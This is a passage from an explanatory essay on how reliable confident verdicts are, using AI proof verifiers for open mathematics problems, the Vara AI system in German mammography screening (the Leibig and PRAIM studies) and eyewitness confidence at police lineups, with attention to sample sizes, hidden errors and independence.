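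For *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for 18 research projects with no known solution. With one model configuration, their verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, or 8%. The experts who had proposed the problems also accepted all 17.

QED's verifier first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and automatically fails the proof if any condition or conclusion has changed. It then looks up every cited theorem to confirm that the source contains it. Only proofs that pass these checks get a line-by-line check of the logic. The people who judged the proofs had also posed the problems, so they knew what each question meant. The word-by-word comparison and the choice of judges both guard against the kind of failure that accounted for a quarter of the graded Erdős solutions.

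Seventeen successes are still a small sample. If they were independent, we could be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 84%, but QED fully solved only five projects, so several of the 17 probably concern the same problem. An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs. They had limited how often they asked busy mathematicians to read a proof.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recommends the opposite priority for searches where valid solutions are rare. The verifier may reject at most a set share of valid solutions, say 5%, and within that limit should reject as many invalid ones as possible. The paper measures the burden on experts as the number of reviews per valid solution kept, which equals one divided by top-bin accuracy.

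Nie and colleagues' verifier first lists possible errors in every part of a solution, then judges each one separately. On research-level problems with known solutions, the verifier, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, rejected 58% of invalid solutions at the 5% limit. A vote among repeated judgments by the same model rejected 36%. Nie and colleagues could apply the limit because they knew which solutions were valid, including those their verifier rejected. A team working on open problems doesn't know this, so it has to use a threshold set on solved problems.

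### Breast screening: the confident "normal"

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. More than 99% of the women have no cancer detected, so most of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

An AI system made by the German company Vara gives each breast screening exam a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The gate that saves work is at the bottom of this scale, where a very low score means "normal". It works like a gate at the maximum score with the scale reversed, so its reliability depends on how few women with the lowest scores have cancer.

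*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a system on past exams. The AI decided the exams it scored as clearly normal or clearly suspicious, and the original radiologist's decision stood for the rest. The study used about 1.2 million exams from eight German screening sites and kept two sites out of the training data. The table gives the results for those two sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams weighted to match a real screening population. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of normal exams cleared.

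| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident exams, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than an average radiologist over all exams, but the combination was better than either on both measures. It also cleared 63% of exams correctly without a radiologist. The AI's AUROC was 0.951 on all exams and 0.982 on those where it was confident. Some of that rise is automatic, since leaving out middling scores usually raises an AUROC. The more useful finding is that the AI outperformed the radiologists on the exams where it was confident.

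This was a simulation, so no radiologist saw or reacted to the AI's verdicts. It also counted only cancers that the screening programme had found at the time. If both radiologists had missed a cancer and the AI also called the case normal, the results would not include the AI's mistake. Vara funded the work and employed several of its authors.

### What happened when radiologists used it

The PRAIM study then followed the system in daily use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them, and the other 201,079 formed the control group. The study was observational because the 119 radiologists chose which exams to read with the AI.

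The AI system used two gates. It tagged 56.7% of exams as normal before anyone read them, but the radiologists still read them all. For the most suspicious exams, about 1.5%, a "safety net" showed an alert and marked the suspicious area if the radiologist had judged the exam normal.

Adjusted for which radiologists read the exams and how the AI had tagged them, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate hardly changed. The adjustment widened the gap considerably, from raw rates of 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the normal-tagged exams in the AI software and switched to their usual program for the harder ones.

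The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 9% of all alerts shown. This gate only prompted a radiologist to look again; that rate would be far too low for a gate that sent women to surgery. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

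Radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged "normal" across both groups, or 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 62 per 10,000 across the whole study. But that count excludes any cancers the radiologists missed, and they may look less carefully when they see a "normal" tag. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal and 30 seconds for exams with no confident verdict. The exams tagged normal were probably easier, so the shorter time doesn't prove that radiologists read them less carefully.

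A comparison of the two groups gives a better clue.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that radiologists found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. Chance could just about explain a gap this large, and the groups also differed because radiologists chose which exams to read with the AI, sometimes after seeing the tag. But the gap would also fit with some radiologists having passed over cancers because of the tag, so the count of 20 may understate the gate's errors.

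Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, this policy would have spared 1,905 women a recall and missed the 20 known cancers. PRAIM did not test the policy on patients or report how the AI would have performed alone.

Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed take longer to appear. The PRAIM team expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count interval cancers, which are those that surface between two screening rounds. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* includes six studies that reported the AI's error rates or its sensitivity and specificity. Two of them counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted interval cancers.

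The choice of which cancers to count can greatly change measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. Sensitivity was 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for the AI, compared with 87.2% for the radiologist and 84.6% for the AI in Leibig and colleagues' study. The countries and systems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from counting cancers that surfaced later. When the Google team ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the thresholds needed recalibrating because the incoming exams differed from the earlier ones.

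### Eyewitnesses as verifiers

An eyewitness at a police lineup is a human verifier who compares each face with a memory, picks one or none, and says how sure they are. Police and courts give most weight to witnesses who are very sure, which makes high confidence a kind of gate.

In 2017, the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed studies of the relationship between eyewitness confidence and accuracy. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a later experiment with children and adults, quotes their conclusion that in most cases high-confidence accuracy is "very high (95%-100% correct)". The claim applies to what they call pristine conditions. The lineup contains one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers, people known to be innocent. The witness is told that the culprit may not be there, the officer running the lineup doesn't know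 who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately.

These conditions prevent other people's beliefs from influencing the witness's confidence score. An officer who knows who the suspect is can give hints, even unintentionally, and praise after a choice can make a hesitant witness certain. The claim also covers only the first test of the witness's memory. After one lineup, a witness may recognise the suspect from that lineup rather than from the crime. The confidence a jury hears at trial is therefore a different score from the one measured in the experiments.

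Critics dispute how often real lineups meet these conditions. Laboratory accuracy can't settle the dispute because experimenters set the conditions. In a particular case, a court may be unable to tell whether the first lineup met them if nobody recorded it.

The 95% figure also depends on which choices are counted in the top bin. Wixted and Wells left out choices of fillers. Suppose witnesses make 100 identifications with high confidence, and 80 are of the culprit, 4 of innocent suspects and 16 of fillers. The witnesses are right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when they choose a suspect. The second percentage is the relevant one for a court, because police already know that the fillers are innocent. But that percentage depends on how police choose suspects. If it is 95% when half of all lineups contain the culprit, it drops to about 86% when only a quarter do.

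Researchers also disagree about whether poor viewing conditions, such as distance or a brief glimpse, reduce accuracy at high confidence. Wixted and Wells proposed that they wouldn't. In theory, a witness with a weak memory could compensate by claiming high confidence less often. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* found that witnesses do roughly this. As conditions worsened, high-confidence identifications of suspects became much rarer, while their accuracy fell somewhat, a decline the study treats as modest.

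Part of its evidence comes from real police lineups, where nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty. The only choices known to be errors are those of fillers. In a fair lineup, witnesses should choose an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler, so the number of fillers chosen helps a statistical model estimate how many innocent suspects were chosen. Accuracy in the field is therefore a model's estimate, whereas in the laboratory the experimenters know who the culprit was.

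The study also notes that few DNA exonerations include a documented confident mistake on the first test. This supports the claim only weakly, because these cases come from convictions that someone managed to overturn, and they reveal a confident mistake only if a record of the first test survives.

### Where the confident verdicts held up

A verifier can keep its top bin reliable by approving fewer cases when the task gets harder, and witnesses seem to do this fairly well. Aletheia also approved fewer cases, but it didn't cut back nearly enough. It returned solutions to nearly all of the olympiad problems and less than a third of the Erdős problems, yet most of the Erdős solutions it approved were flawed.

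The mammogram system had to adapt less than the mathematics one. Vara set its thresholds on earlier exams from the same national programme, and over 99% of women had no detected cancer to begin with, whereas correct solutions to the Erdős problems were rare. The mammogram system's answers were also easier to judge, because a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious area is cancer. For some Erdős problems, mathematicians spent longer working out what the problem meant and whether someone had already solved it than checking the proof.

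Confident verdicts were also more trustworthy when reached independently of other opinions. QED's verifier isn't given the reasoning that led to a proof, and in a well-run lineup the witness doesn't learn from the officer who the suspect is. In PRAIM, the safety net alerted radiologists only after they had made a decision, but the "normal" tag was visible from the start.

To measure that tag's error rate, a screening programme could hide it for a random sample of exams and then follow the women for several years. The sample would have to be very large. If the tag had been hidden on a random tenth of the AI group's normal exams, screening would have found only about four cancers in them, even at the control group's higher rate.
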